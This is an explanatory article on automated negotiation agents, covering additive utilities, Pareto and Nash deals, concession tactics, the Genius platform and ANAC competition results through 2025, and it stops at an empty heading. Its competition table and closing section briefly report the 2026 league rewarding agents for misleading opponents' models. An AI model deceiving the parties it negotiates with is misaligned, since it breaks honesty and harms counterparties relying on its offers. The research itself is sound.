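# Automated negotiation agents, from the ANAC competitions to learned dialogue negotiators

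## What does a negotiating agent do?

Automated negotiation is the part of artificial intelligence research that builds negotiating agents, which are programs that can bargain. A negotiating agent acts for an owner, who may be a person, a firm or one department of a firm, and tries to reach an agreement with another party that wants something different. The other party may be another program or a person. Most agents built before large language models exchanged offers in a fixed format, much like an order form, though some later ones bargained in English.

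Baarslag's doctoral thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop* (2014), collects the usual reasons for having a program negotiate. A program saves time and money, spares its owner an awkward confrontation, and can look through many more possible deals than a person would. The uses he lists include balancing the load on an electricity grid, finding parking spaces, routing telephone calls, and determining which Mars rover is better equipped for a task.

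Some researchers design protocols, the rules that fix who may send which message and when. Others take the protocol as given and design the agent's strategy under it, and most work on negotiating agents is about strategy. *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* (Kraus, 2001) surveys bargaining alongside auctions, coalition formation and contracting, which are other ways for self-interested programs to reach agreements.

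### Issues, bids and utilities

Before two agents can bargain, they need a domain, which lists the issues under negotiation and the values each issue can take. Both agents know the domain. A bid, or offer, proposes one value for every issue.

Suppose a buyer and a supplier must settle three issues: price (low, middle or high), delivery (fast or slow) and warranty (long or short). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible deals. One of them, written low/slow/short, is a low price with slow delivery and a short warranty.

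Each agent also has a utility function, a private score from 0 to 1 for every possible deal. The most common form is linear additive. The agent scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds up the results:

u(deal) = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + wₙ·eₙ

Here eᵢ is the score of the deal's value for issue i, wᵢ is the issue's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The buyer cares most about price, so its weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for warranty. It scores a low price, fast delivery and a long warranty at 1, a middle price at 0.5, and everything else at 0. The supplier cares most about the warranty, perhaps because repairs are expensive, and its weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its scores are the reverse of the buyer's, with a high price, slow delivery and a short warranty at 1, a middle price at 0.5, and everything else at 0.

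In the middle/fast/short deal, the buyer gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, and the supplier gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. This table shows the results of the same calculation for all twelve deals.

| Deal (price/delivery/warranty) | Buyer | Supplier | Sum | Product | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low/fast/long | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | yes |
| low/fast/short | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.45 | yes |
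| low/slow/long | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 | no |
| low/slow/short | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.48 | yes |
| middle/fast/long | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | no |
| middle/fast/short | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | no |
| middle/slow/long | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | no |
| middle/slow/short | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 | yes |
| high/fast/long | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | no |
| high/fast/short | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.21 | no |
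| high/slow/long | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | no |
| high/slow/short | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | yes |

Baarslag points out that the additive form cannot express a dependency between issues. Three separate weights cannot represent the preferences of a buyer who wants the long warranty only when the price is high. Real domains can also be far larger than this one. Ten issues with ten values each make ten billion deals, too many to put in a table. In November 2026, de Jonge added a chapter on large and complex domains to *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), an open textbook that he extends every few months.

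### Which deals are good?

With middle/fast/short, the two sides meet in the middle on price, each gets its way on one of the other issues, and both end up with 0.6. Low/slow/short also gives the buyer 0.6, but it gives the supplier 0.8. Compared with the first deal, the buyer loses 0.3 on delivery and gains 0.3 on price, while the supplier gains 0.3 on delivery and loses only 0.1 on price.

A deal is Pareto-optimal if any change that helps one side hurts the other. Five of the twelve deals qualify. Two of those five give one party everything and the other nothing, because Pareto optimality rules out waste but does not require fairness.

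Researchers need a further standard to choose among the Pareto-optimal deals. One is social welfare, the sum of the two utilities. Low/fast/short and low/slow/short tie at 1.4 on this measure, because delivery matters equally to both sides and a switch from fast to slow moves 0.3 from the buyer to the supplier. Another is the Nash point, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. For the same total, the product is higher when the gains are more equal, so low/slow/short scores 0.48 and low/fast/short scores 0.45, which makes low/slow/short the Nash point.

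Each agent has a reservation value, the utility it receives if no deal is reached, and it has no reason to accept anything worth less. The Nash point counts only each side's gains above that value. In the example both reservation values are 0, so the gains equal the utilities. (Baarslag's formula multiplies the plain utilities, which gives the same result here.) If the buyer has a rival quote worth 0.5, its reservation value rises to 0.5. Low/slow/short then yields (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.08 and low/fast/short yields (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.20, so the Nash point moves to the deal with fast delivery. By this standard, a good alternative entitles the buyer to more.

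Negotiators' interests need not conflict on every issue. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, repeat a case from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa in which a police union and a city hall discovered partway through their talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired, and quickly agreed on it. Faratin and colleagues remove such issues at the start and let their agents bargain over the rest.

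### Taking turns against a clock

The usual protocol for two agents is alternating offers. One agent makes a bid, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The agents take turns until one of them accepts or walks away, or the deadline passes.

In the example, the buyer might open with low/fast/long, its favourite, and the supplier might answer with high/slow/short. The buyer then makes a concession, a move to a bid worth less to the bidder than its earlier ones, by giving up the long warranty. The offer's value falls only from 1.0 to 0.9 for the buyer and rises from 0 to 0.5 for the supplier. The supplier comes down to a middle price, which lowers its offer's value by 0.1 for itself and raises it by 0.3 for the buyer. The buyer now offers slow delivery as well, and the supplier accepts low/slow/short.

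The negotiation could easily have gone worse if the buyer had conceded first on price. Offering middle/fast/long would have lowered the buyer's utility by 0.3 and raised the supplier's by 0.1. The buyer cannot tell during the negotiation which of the two concessions helps the supplier more, because it sees only its own column of the table.

At each turn, the agent decides whether to accept the current offer and, if not, what to propose instead. A good proposal depends on what the other side wants, so most agents also keep an opponent model, a running estimate of the other side's preferences or strategy.

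The deadline may be a number of rounds or a length of real time. Real time makes negotiation harder because neither agent can predict how long the other will take to compute its next offer, so neither can tell how many offers are left. Some negotiations also have a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, which reduces a deal's value the later it is reached. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a deal worth u at the start is worth u·dᵗ at time t. With d = 0.5, low/slow/short agreed at half-time is worth about 0.42 to the buyer and 0.57 to the supplier. Both would have done better by agreeing to the wasteful middle/fast/short at the start, when it was worth 0.6 to each.

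Baarslag gives two reasons for imposing a deadline or a discount. Without either, the agents would never have an incentive to accept an offer, and an agent with unlimited time could keep trying bids until it had learned the other side's preferences.

### From postmen to telephone companies

Baarslag traces interest in automated negotiators to the early 1980s and work such as Smith's Contract Net Protocol, in which one program announces a task and others bid to carry it out. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin later developed much of the theory, and their book *Rules of Encounter* appeared in 1994. AAMAS (2026), the main conference on autonomous agents, lists the book among its 2026 Influential Paper Award winners.

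Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined engineers from rival companies agreeing on a protocol for their machines. Each company would then program its own agent selfishly, so the rules had to make selfish agents behave well. In their standard example, two postmen meet at the post office, each with a sack of letters, and can swap letters before they set out. A deal is a new division of the letters. Its utility to a postman is the walking distance it saves him, so a deal that shortens his round from five miles to three has a utility of two. If the postmen cannot agree, each delivers his own sack.

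Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguished three kinds of domain. In a task-oriented domain, agents have jobs they can hand to one another without getting in each other's way. In a state-oriented domain, one agent's actions can help or obstruct the other's. In a worth-oriented domain, the agents also rate outcomes by degrees, so either can settle for less than its full goal. The example of the buyer and the supplier is closest to this third kind.

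If the postmen can see the letters in each other's sacks, they have little left to negotiate, because they can compute the division with the highest product of utilities and agree on it. Negotiation is harder when the sacks are closed, because each postman has to take the other's word for what is inside. Rosenschein and Zlotkin worked out under which rules a postman would benefit from lying about his letters.

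By the late 1990s researchers were building negotiating agents for businesses. The ADEPT project, which Faratin and colleagues drew on, developed agents to manage business processes. In one scenario, British Telecom had to quote customers a price for designing a network. Up to six types of agent took part, for sales, customer service, design, legal advice, site surveys and the outside firms that checked a customer's credit. The customer service agent chose a credit checker by bargaining over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. The design agent bargained with the legal agent over timing and, if the site needed a visit, with the surveyors' agent over timing and price.

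Unlike the departments of one company, the credit checkers had no reason to cooperate. They also changed often, so the customer service agent regularly negotiated with ones it had not dealt with before.

### Why designers turned to rules of thumb

Game theory defines exactly how a rational bargainer should act by finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing only its own. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the classic example for alternating offers. Two players divide one unit of money, and each round of delay multiplies what they get by a factor δ. Suppose whoever makes the offer can keep x. A player who refuses makes the next offer and can then keep x, which is worth δx today. The first player must therefore offer δx, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first player keeps about 0.53 and the other accepts at once.

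The calculation works because both players know the size of the prize, what it is worth to each of them and how much a delay hurts. Raiffa's model of two-party bargaining, which can find the efficient deals when both sides use additive scoring, makes corresponding assumptions, but Faratin and colleagues found that their agents could not rely on them. Competitors do not disclose their scores, and Faratin and colleagues considered this objection sufficient on its own because "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". Competitors also hide how they evaluate offers and arrive at counteroffers, and the agents may not even know whether there is any deal that both could accept. The model also leaves out deadlines and resources such as the number of rival suppliers still in the talks.

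In the buyer and supplier example, which deals are best depends on the supplier's hidden weights. Suppose the supplier had the buyer's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the twelve deals and the buyer stayed the same. The two utilities would then always add up to 1, so any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. All twelve deals would be Pareto-optimal, and low/slow/short, previously the best joint deal, would tie with three others for the highest product of utilities. The buyer would see the same domain in both cases.

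Game theory can handle hidden preferences if each player has a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the kinds of opponent it might face. Baarslag's agents are not given a prior, and they start without even knowing how the opponent ranks the issues. His thesis opens with the story of the chemist Leo Baekeland, who faced similar uncertainty in 1899 when he travelled to see George Eastman about selling his photographic paper business. Baekeland planned to ask for $50,000 and doubted he would get $25,000, but Eastman spoke first and offered a million.

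So designers settled for heuristics, rules of thumb that rely only on the agent's own utilities, the time elapsed and the offers so far. Faratin and colleagues gave their agents simple formulas for when and how far to concede, aiming to get each agent the highest-scoring deal that the other side would accept.

I think their argument rules out only a single strategy that is optimal against every opponent. An agent that makes a definite assumption about its opponent again has a function to optimise. Baarslag later derived optimal rules for bidding and accepting against particular classes of opponent, though how well such a rule works depends on how accurate its assumption is.

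Heuristics aren't proven to be optimal, and intuition is an unreliable substitute for proof. Faratin and colleagues predicted that when deadlines were long, the agents slowest to concede would earn the most on average. In their simulations, those agents got excellent terms when they reached a deal, but they reached so few that agents conceding at a steady pace earned more on average.

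## How are negotiating agents tested?

Designers have to test their rules of thumb, and the results depend on the opponents and domains they choose. The organisers of ANAC, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, recall that designers used to present their own agents and claim an improvement based on good results in a few example domains. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University therefore built Genius, a shared test platform, and used it to start the yearly competition in 2010.

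### The Genius platform

Genius is a free Java program that runs negotiations between agents, singly or in tournaments. It supplies the protocol, the clock, domains with ready-made utility functions, and opponent strategies. *GENIUS* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) lists seven domains and six strategies in the early collection. The largest of these domains, from Raiffa's case about a police union and a city, has over seven million possible deals. A person can also negotiate against an agent by exchanging offers on screen.

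An agent's designer writes two main pieces of code, one that receives the opponent's proposals and one that makes the agent's own. During a negotiation, the agent can look up the issues and their values, calculate its own utility for any bid, read its own reservation value and discount factor, and check the time. It sees every bid the opponent makes, but not the opponent's utility function.

For the researcher, Genius plots every possible deal by its utility to each side, marks the Pareto-optimal deals and the Nash point, and traces the agents' bids across the plot. It logs the number of rounds and the utility each agent received. It also classifies the agents' moves, which can expose mistakes that an agent cannot detect. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example moves from low/fast/short to low/slow/long. The move lowers the buyer's utility by 0.2, so from the buyer's side it looks like a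 concession, but it also lowers the supplier's utility by 0.2. Lin and colleagues call such a move "unfortunate".

### Sixty-five student agents

Lin and colleagues ran two experiments with students to test whether Genius helps people design better agents. In the first, 51 undergraduates each wrote an agent meant to work in many domains. They had only one domain to practise on, a negotiation between an employer and a job candidate with 1,296 possible deals, and their copy of Genius lacked the analytical tools. Each agent then negotiated with all 51 agents, including itself, in both roles, for a total of 5,202 negotiations. Afterwards the students received the tools and had several days to revise their agents.

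The revised agents averaged 525 points as the employer, up from 517, and 505 as the candidate, up from 490. Both gains were statistically significant but were only about 2% and 3% of the range of possible scores. In a domain the students had never seen, a negotiation between Britain and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty, the revised agents reached a deal in only 32.3% of negotiations, compared with 64.4% in the familiar domain.

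The second experiment tested whether more practice material would help. Fourteen graduate students first built agents using the job domain. They then received the tobacco domain as a second example, and half also received logs of their agents' earlier negotiations. Some used the logs to find bugs or realised that their agents were so strict that talks kept breaking down. Lin and colleagues then ran the old and new versions in a third domain the students had not seen, a project plan with 15,625 possible deals. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 66.5% to 76.8%. Average scores rose from 11,357 to 13,348 in one role, which was statistically significant, and from 10,655 to 12,113 in the other, which was not.

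A second domain seems to have made the agents more general. However, neither experiment included students who revised their agents without new material, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The revised agents also played against other revised agents, which may have been easier to reach a deal with.

### How an ANAC tournament runs

Seven teams from five universities entered the first ANAC in May 2010. Each agent negotiates with every other agent in several domains, without knowing its opponent's preferences or strategy. The 2010 domains were a sale of bicycle parts (180 possible deals), the tobacco treaty (576) and a holiday for two friends (188,160). Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won the tournament by coming first in the holiday domain and second in the other two.

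The deadline has changed over the years. In 2010 each agent had three minutes of its own, and from 2011 the two agents shared three minutes. By 2022 they shared one minute, and since 2024 the organisers have set the deadline in rounds.

Comparing negotiating agents fairly takes many repeated negotiations. In the 2022 tournament, described in *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023), 19 agents formed 171 pairs, and each pair met in 50 randomly generated domains. Because a random domain may favour one side, the organisers then erased everything the agents had stored and ran the 50 negotiations again with the utility functions swapped. They ran the whole procedure five times, for a total of 171 × 50 × 2 × 5 = 85,500 negotiations.

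An agent's score for one negotiation is its utility for the deal, or its reservation value (often 0) if the talks fail. The agent with the highest average score wins the main prize. Many ANAC editions have also had a prize for good joint results, measured by social welfare, by the product of the two utilities or, in 2024, by closeness to the Nash point. The two prizes can go to different agents. In Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues' *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (2020), AgentGG came first for individual utility with an average of 0.76 but only fifth for the product of utilities, while winkyAgent came first for the product and seventh for individual utility.

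ANAC's rules bar teams from exploiting bugs, changing or contacting an agent during the tournament, or designing an agent to help another particular agent. ANAC publishes the agents' code afterwards, so later entrants can study past winners and practise against them. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, concludes that ranking agents by average score is not robust enough.

### A new challenge each year

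The organisers change the main league's task almost every year. The table is based on ANAC's list and Renting's history for the years up to 2022, and on the organisers' rules and reports for later years.

| Year | Challenge in the main league | What it was meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Two agents with hidden additive utilities | Bargaining with an unknown opponent |
| 2011 | Discount factors | Settling early when delay is costly |
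| 2012 | Private reservation values | Refusing deals that are worse than no deal |
| 2013 | Stored data from earlier negotiations, with anonymous opponents | Learning across domains |
| 2014 | Nonlinear utilities and up to 10⁵⁰ possible deals | Searching a domain too large to list |
| 2015 | More than two parties | Bidding and accepting in a group |
| 2016 | More than two parties, sharing a smart energy grid | Group bargaining in a practical setting |
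| 2017, 2018 | More than two parties, repeating the same negotiation six times | Learning from earlier rounds with the same opponents |
| 2019 | A ranking of some deals in place of the agent's own utility function | Bargaining for a user who cannot state exact preferences |
| 2020 | A very short ranking, with more information at a price | Managing with as little information from the user as possible |
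| 2021 | Stored data about named opponents, under strict controls | Adapting to particular opponents |
| 2022, 2023 | Stored data about named opponents, with free use of storage | The same, with simpler rules |
| 2024 | The opponent's utility function known, its reservation value hidden | Estimating the least an opponent will accept |
| 2025 | Several deals in a row with different opponents | Planning ahead across negotiations |
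| 2026 | Misleading the opponent's model | Deception and defences against it |

The organisers made several of these changes in response to what agents had done the year before. In 2010 almost every negotiation used up the full time, so they introduced discount factors to reward earlier deals. A few years later, agents for two-party negotiations with additive utilities were improving only slightly from year to year, so the organisers moved on to harder problems.

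For 2014, the ANAC organisers dropped additive utility functions. In *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues describe the utility functions as sets of conditions, each with a value. If one condition is worth 5 and another 10, a deal that meets both is worth 15, and changing a single issue may lose either amount. Agents could not inspect the conditions and could only ask for the utility of one bid at a time. Because the domains had between 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁰ possible deals, agents had to search even to find a bid that was good for themselves. A full round-robin of 19 agents would have taken 1,026 hours, so the organisers split the field into three qualifying groups and sent ten agents to the final.

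The 2021 challenge failed for a different reason. All pairs of agents negotiated in the same domains at the same time, so an agent could have recorded what it learned about a domain and used it against its next opponent. To prevent this, the organisers gave agents access to their records only between phases of the tournament. Renting reports that this scheme was too complicated for entrants. Only eight teams submitted agents, and two of those agents learned from earlier encounters. In 2022 the organisers never reused a domain, so they could let agents store whatever they liked, and 11 of the 19 agents learned from earlier encounters.

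The rules can also make an old tactic attractive again. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* that most agents waited until the last moment to act, because the 2024 rules had no discount factor and a late deal was worth as much as an early one.

### NegMAS and the supply chain league

In 2022, Renting and the other organisers changed the main league's default language from Java to Python so that entrants could use Python's many machine learning packages. The rules for 2023 (ANL, 2023) specified a Python version of GeniusWeb, the successor to Genius. Since 2024 the main league has run on NegMAS, a Python platform by Yasser Mohammad, Shinji Nakadai and Amy Greenwald for negotiations inside a larger simulated world.

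The Supply Chain Management League, which ANAC added in 2019, tests agents in a simulated supply chain. Each agent manages a factory that buys materials, turns them into products and sells them, and the agent with the highest profit wins. Some factories have fixed contracts to buy raw materials and others have fixed contracts to sell finished goods, but no factory has both. A factory can therefore make a profit only by negotiating, usually with several partners at once.

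In the main league an agent normally starts with a utility function, but in a supply chain the value of a contract depends on the factory's costs and its other contracts. Suppose a factory has to buy 10 units of material at 10 each and spends 2 on processing each unit it sells. If it sells all 10 units at 14, its profit is 140 − 100 − 20 = 20. If it holds out for a higher price of 15 and sells only 8, its profit falls to 120 − 100 − 16 = 4, minus a penalty for the two units left over.

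The league has two tracks. In OneShot, each agent either buys or sells, and products perish overnight, so each day's profit depends only on that day's contracts. In Standard, factories can store products at a cost and agree on delivery dates, and many have to buy and sell at the same time. Agents in Standard therefore have to consider the contracts they might make later when they judge today's offers.

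### ANAC 2025

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that 142 researchers in 42 teams entered the 2025 competition. The main league received 17 agents, and 12 of them reached the final.

In each game, one agent acted as the centre agent and negotiated with several edge agents, one after another. The centre agent's utility depended on the whole set of deals it made, and it could not change an earlier deal. ANAC's rules document, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), gives the example of Claire, who wants to arrange dinners with two friends and phones Ace before Bo. A dinner on Tuesday alone is worth 0.7 to her, Monday alone 0.5, and Monday and Wednesday together 0.9. If she agrees on Tuesday with Ace, she is sure of 0.7. If she agrees on Monday, she gets 0.9 if Bo then accepts Wednesday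 and 0.5 if he refuses. If Bo accepts with probability p, Monday is worth 0.5 + 0.4p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above one half.

Claire has few possibilities to consider, but their number grows exponentially with the number of edge agents. In another of ANAC's examples, a buyer wants 10 units in total from four sellers. Each negotiation can end with zero to five units, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. With ten sellers there would be about 60 million. Aydoğan and colleagues call the resulting "memory explosion" the biggest challenge of the league. Some teams dealt with it by examining only a sample.

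RUFL, by Garrett Seo of Rutgers University, shared first place. It builds a tree in which each branch is a possible result of a coming negotiation, and stops at a set depth to save time. It then needs a probability for each branch, which it calculates from the branch's expected utility v with a softmax formula:

p(branch) = e^(v/T) / (the sum of e^(v/T) over all the branches)

The formula assigns higher probabilities to branches that are better for RUFL, and the temperature T controls how much higher. For Claire after a deal on Monday, the branches are worth 0.9 and 0.5. With T = 0.2, the formula gives an 88% chance that Bo accepts Wednesday, so Monday is worth about 0.85 and she should prefer it to Tuesday. This forecast is optimistic because the 88% is based on what Claire wants, without any information about Bo.

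The other winner, SAC Agent, by Hossein Savari of the University of Tehran, avoids the problem by acting as if no further deals will follow. In Claire's place, it would value Monday at 0.5 and choose Tuesday. Its strength lies in how it lowers its demands over time, at a rate set by a model trained with soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

The final score was the mean of an agent's average utility as centre and as edge:

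| Agent | As centre | As edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance. The three best results give this little support, because SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent both ignored future deals, and SAC Agent scored highest of the three as centre. It might have scored even higher by considering future deals, but nobody has tested a version that does.

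In the supply chain league, 11 teams qualified for OneShot and 9 for Standard. For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied mainly on rules about running a factory rather than elaborate models of their opponents. ASO, which won Standard, calculates what a product will cost to make and store and does not sell it for less. Three agents shared first place in OneShot. CostAverseAgent prioritizes avoiding losses over pursuing large profits, and AlmostEqualAgent shares the gains with its partners to reach agreement quickly. Rchan is more elaborate, changing its targets and estimating the state of the market.

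Aydoğan and colleagues' explanation is that keeping costs down and avoiding risk earns more than modelling opponents when an agent is in many negotiations at once and the market is volatile. The factory example suggests why. Much of the profit comes from matching the quantities bought and sold, which an agent can do using its own contracts and current offers. CautiousOneShotAgent, which won OneShot in 2024, worked this way, searching combinations of the offers it had received for the one that left the smallest surplus or shortage.

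CautiousOneShotAgent also took part in 2025 and scored 1.0915, slightly more than the three new winners, which scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. From 2020 to 2024, every finalist in the league had beaten the previous year's winner. The rules had stayed the same since 2023 and everyone could read the earlier agents' code, so entrants may have already found most of the easy improvements.

### What comes next

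The 2026 ANAC competition ended in Bremen on August 20. In the main league, agents earned points both for good deals and for misleading their opponents (ANAC, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026*, 2026). The other two leagues were the supply chain league and one in which agents bargain with people.

The next ANAC, the 18th, will take place at the AI conference IJCAI in Kyoto from August 7 to 13, 2027. ANAC (2026) expects to run the same three leagues and has announced a fourth, Hybrid Intelligence, in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team with a third party and are scored on their joint result. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) page still describes the task of misleading an opponent, but the organisers have not yet published the 2027 rules.

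## How does an agent choose its offers?

Most agents first decide how much utility to ask for at that moment, then look for a bid worth about that much. To set that target utility, many designers still start from the tactics that Faratin and colleagues set out in 1998. These tactics let an agent concede according to the time left, the supply of some other resource, or the opponent's concessions.

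### Conceding by the clock

A time-dependent tactic lowers the agent's demands as the deadline approaches, whatever the opponent does. Its usual form is:

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) · (1 − F(t))

F(t) = k + (1 − k) · t^(1/e)

Here u(t) is the target utility, the amount the agent asks for at time t, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Pmax is the most the agent will ask for and Pmin the least, usually its reservation value. F(t) is the share of the distance from Pmax to Pmin that the agent has given up by time t. The constant k is the share it gives up in its opening offer, so an agent with k = 0 opens at Pmax. The designer chooses e (a setting here, not the mathematical constant) to fix the pace. With k = 0, Pmin = 0 and Pmax = 1, the targets are:

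| Time t | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tactics with e below 1 are called Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to change it. Tactics with e above 1 are conceders, and e = 1 gives a linear tactic. At half time, the Boulware agent in the table has given up about 3% of its range and the conceder about 71%.

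Faratin and colleagues used a second curve, F(t) = k^((1 − t)^e), where k must be above 0. With a low e, an agent using this curve holds out even longer. For k = 0.1 and e = 0.2, after 90% of the time, an agent has given up 63% of its range under the first formula and 23% under the second.

The 1998 tactics worked on each issue separately, setting a price or a delivery time directly instead of a target utility for the whole deal. This can miss deals that are better for both sides. Suppose that delivery and warranty in the buyer and supplier example also had middle values, worth half the maximum to both sides. If both agents conceded on every issue at the same pace, they would meet in the middle on all three and get 0.5 each, while low/slow/short gives them 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with one target for the whole deal can concede on one issue and hold firm on another.

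### From a target to a bid

The buyer's twelve possible deals have only eight different values, so many targets match no deal exactly. Suppose the buyer offers the least valuable deal that still meets its target. At half time, the Boulware buyer, with a target of 0.97, is still offering low/fast/long, its most valuable deal. The linear buyer, with a target of 0.50, can choose between low/slow/short and middle/fast/short, both worth 0.6. The conceder can choose between middle/slow/short and high/fast/short, both worth 0.3.

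Several bids can meet the same target because a gain on one issue can offset a loss on another, as with price and delivery for the linear buyer. The supplier, however, does better with low/slow/short. Some agents pick at random among such bids, and others use a model of the opponent's preferences to pick the one the opponent probably likes best.

A lower target can also lead to an "unfortunate" move, an offer that is worse for both sides than the previous one. When the supplier's target falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its offer changes from low/slow/short to high/fast/short, and the offer's value to the buyer drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

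### Scarce resources and imitation

Resource-dependent tactics replace the clock with something else that can run out:

F = k + (1 − k) · exp(−r)

Here r is the amount of the resource left, such as the number of suppliers still in talks with a buyer. With k = 0, a buyer facing four suppliers gives up exp(−4), or about 2%, of its range, and a buyer with one supplier left gives up about 37%. Faratin and colleagues also let r shrink as a conversation grew longer, so an agent became more willing to settle with a partner it had exchanged many messages with.

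Behaviour-dependent tactics imitate the opponent, which protects an agent from giving a lot and getting little back. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a buyer who will pay at most £20 and a seller who will accept no less than £17. The buyer opens at £10, the seller asks for £25, and the buyer goes up to £12. A seller using absolute tit-for-tat matches the £2 increase with a £2 cut and asks for £23. (The full rule adds a small random amount, which can help the agents out of a dead end.) A seller using relative tit-for-tat matches the proportional change instead and asks for 25 × 10/12 = £20.83. Averaged tit-for-tat responds to the opponent's changes over several recent offers, so a single odd offer has less effect.

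Sierra and colleagues showed that under relative tit-for-tat, the product of the two latest prices stays constant as long as the imitator is within its limits. In this example the product is 10 × 25 = 250. When the buyer reaches £15, the formula gives the seller an asking price of £16.67. That is below the seller's minimum, so it stops at £17 and eventually sells at that price, the lowest it would accept. If the buyer had opened at £12 and the seller at £35, the product would have been 420. The seller would still have asked for £21 when the buyer reached its £20 limit, and the talks would have failed even though both would have accepted any price from £17 to £20.

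An agent can also mix tactics. If a time-dependent tactic produces a price of £24 and an imitation tactic produces £20, a seller that gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25 asks for £23. Each issue has its own set of weights, which add up to 1. Faratin and colleagues define a strategy as the rule that changes these weights during the negotiation. An agent might start with all the weight on a Boulware tactic and gradually shift it to a conceder tactic as time runs short. Progress in talks with one supplier can also change the weights that a buyer uses with another.

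### What the simulations found

Faratin and colleagues tested pure (unmixed) tactics in negotiations over a single price. They took three tactics from each family and played every tactic against all nine in two hundred random settings. The two sides' price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and failing to reach one scored zero.

With long deadlines, the linear tactic and the two resource-dependent tactics that conceded at a similar pace earned the most. The imitators came close behind, followed by Boulware, which missed too many deals, and then the conceders. Boulware probably missed deals because the two agents' deadlines could differ in the simulations, so a Boulware agent could still be holding out when its opponent's time expired. Sierra and colleagues had proved that two time-dependent agents with overlapping ranges and the same deadline always agree, because both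 reach their limits at the end.

Holding out also took more messages. When Faratin and colleagues charged the agents for each message, Boulware fell behind the conceders.

With short deadlines, most tactics made fewer deals and earned less. Only the conceders kept their share of deals near its earlier level, and they overtook Boulware in average utility. The linear tactic again did best. Two of the resource-dependent tactics did badly because they counted messages rather than time, so they conceded no faster when the deadline was near.

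A seller that opened near the top of its range earned more on average than one that opened near the bottom, but its negotiations took longer.

These rankings depend on the mix of opponents, and Faratin and colleagues expected different results in a population of only Boulware agents. The Boulware tactics in the main test were also extreme, conceding little until the end, and versions closer to linear did better. The simulations therefore support conceding at a moderate pace against varied opponents when the deadline is uncertain, but they don't establish that linear concession is best in general.

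### Nice Tit for Tat

Imitation becomes harder when a deal has several issues, because an agent cannot see how much utility the opponent gives up in an offer. *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) describes an agent that measures concessions by its own utility function, the only one it knows for certain. If the opponent's offer improves by that measure, the agent gives up some of its own utility in return.

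Simple mirroring would make such an agent too generous. An opponent that raised its offers from 0 to 0.5 would bring the agent down from 1 to 0.5, and in many domains both sides can get much more than half. Nice Tit for Tat therefore estimates the opponent's preferences, uses them to estimate the Nash point, and aims for that. If the opponent has moved 70% of the way to the Nash point, the agent also moves 70% of the way from its own side.

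In the example, the Nash point is low/slow/short, worth 0.6 to the buyer. Suppose the supplier moves from high/slow/short, worth nothing to the buyer, to middle/slow/short, worth 0.3. The supplier has moved half the distance to the Nash point, so the buyer does the same, lowering its target from 1.0 to 0.8. Plain mirroring would have lowered the target to 0.7. Among the bids near its target, the agent then picks the one that is best for the opponent according to its model.

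Nice Tit for Tat reached the 2011 ANAC final but did not rank among the top agents. Baarslag and colleagues found that it was the only agent in the tournament that matched its opponents' behaviour. It conceded little to tough opponents, but it also made concessions to those that conceded easily, and so missed points that its rivals took. De Jonge's later MiCRO strategy also reacts to the opponent, but it answers each new offer with the smallest concession it can make.

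### Predicting the opponent's pace

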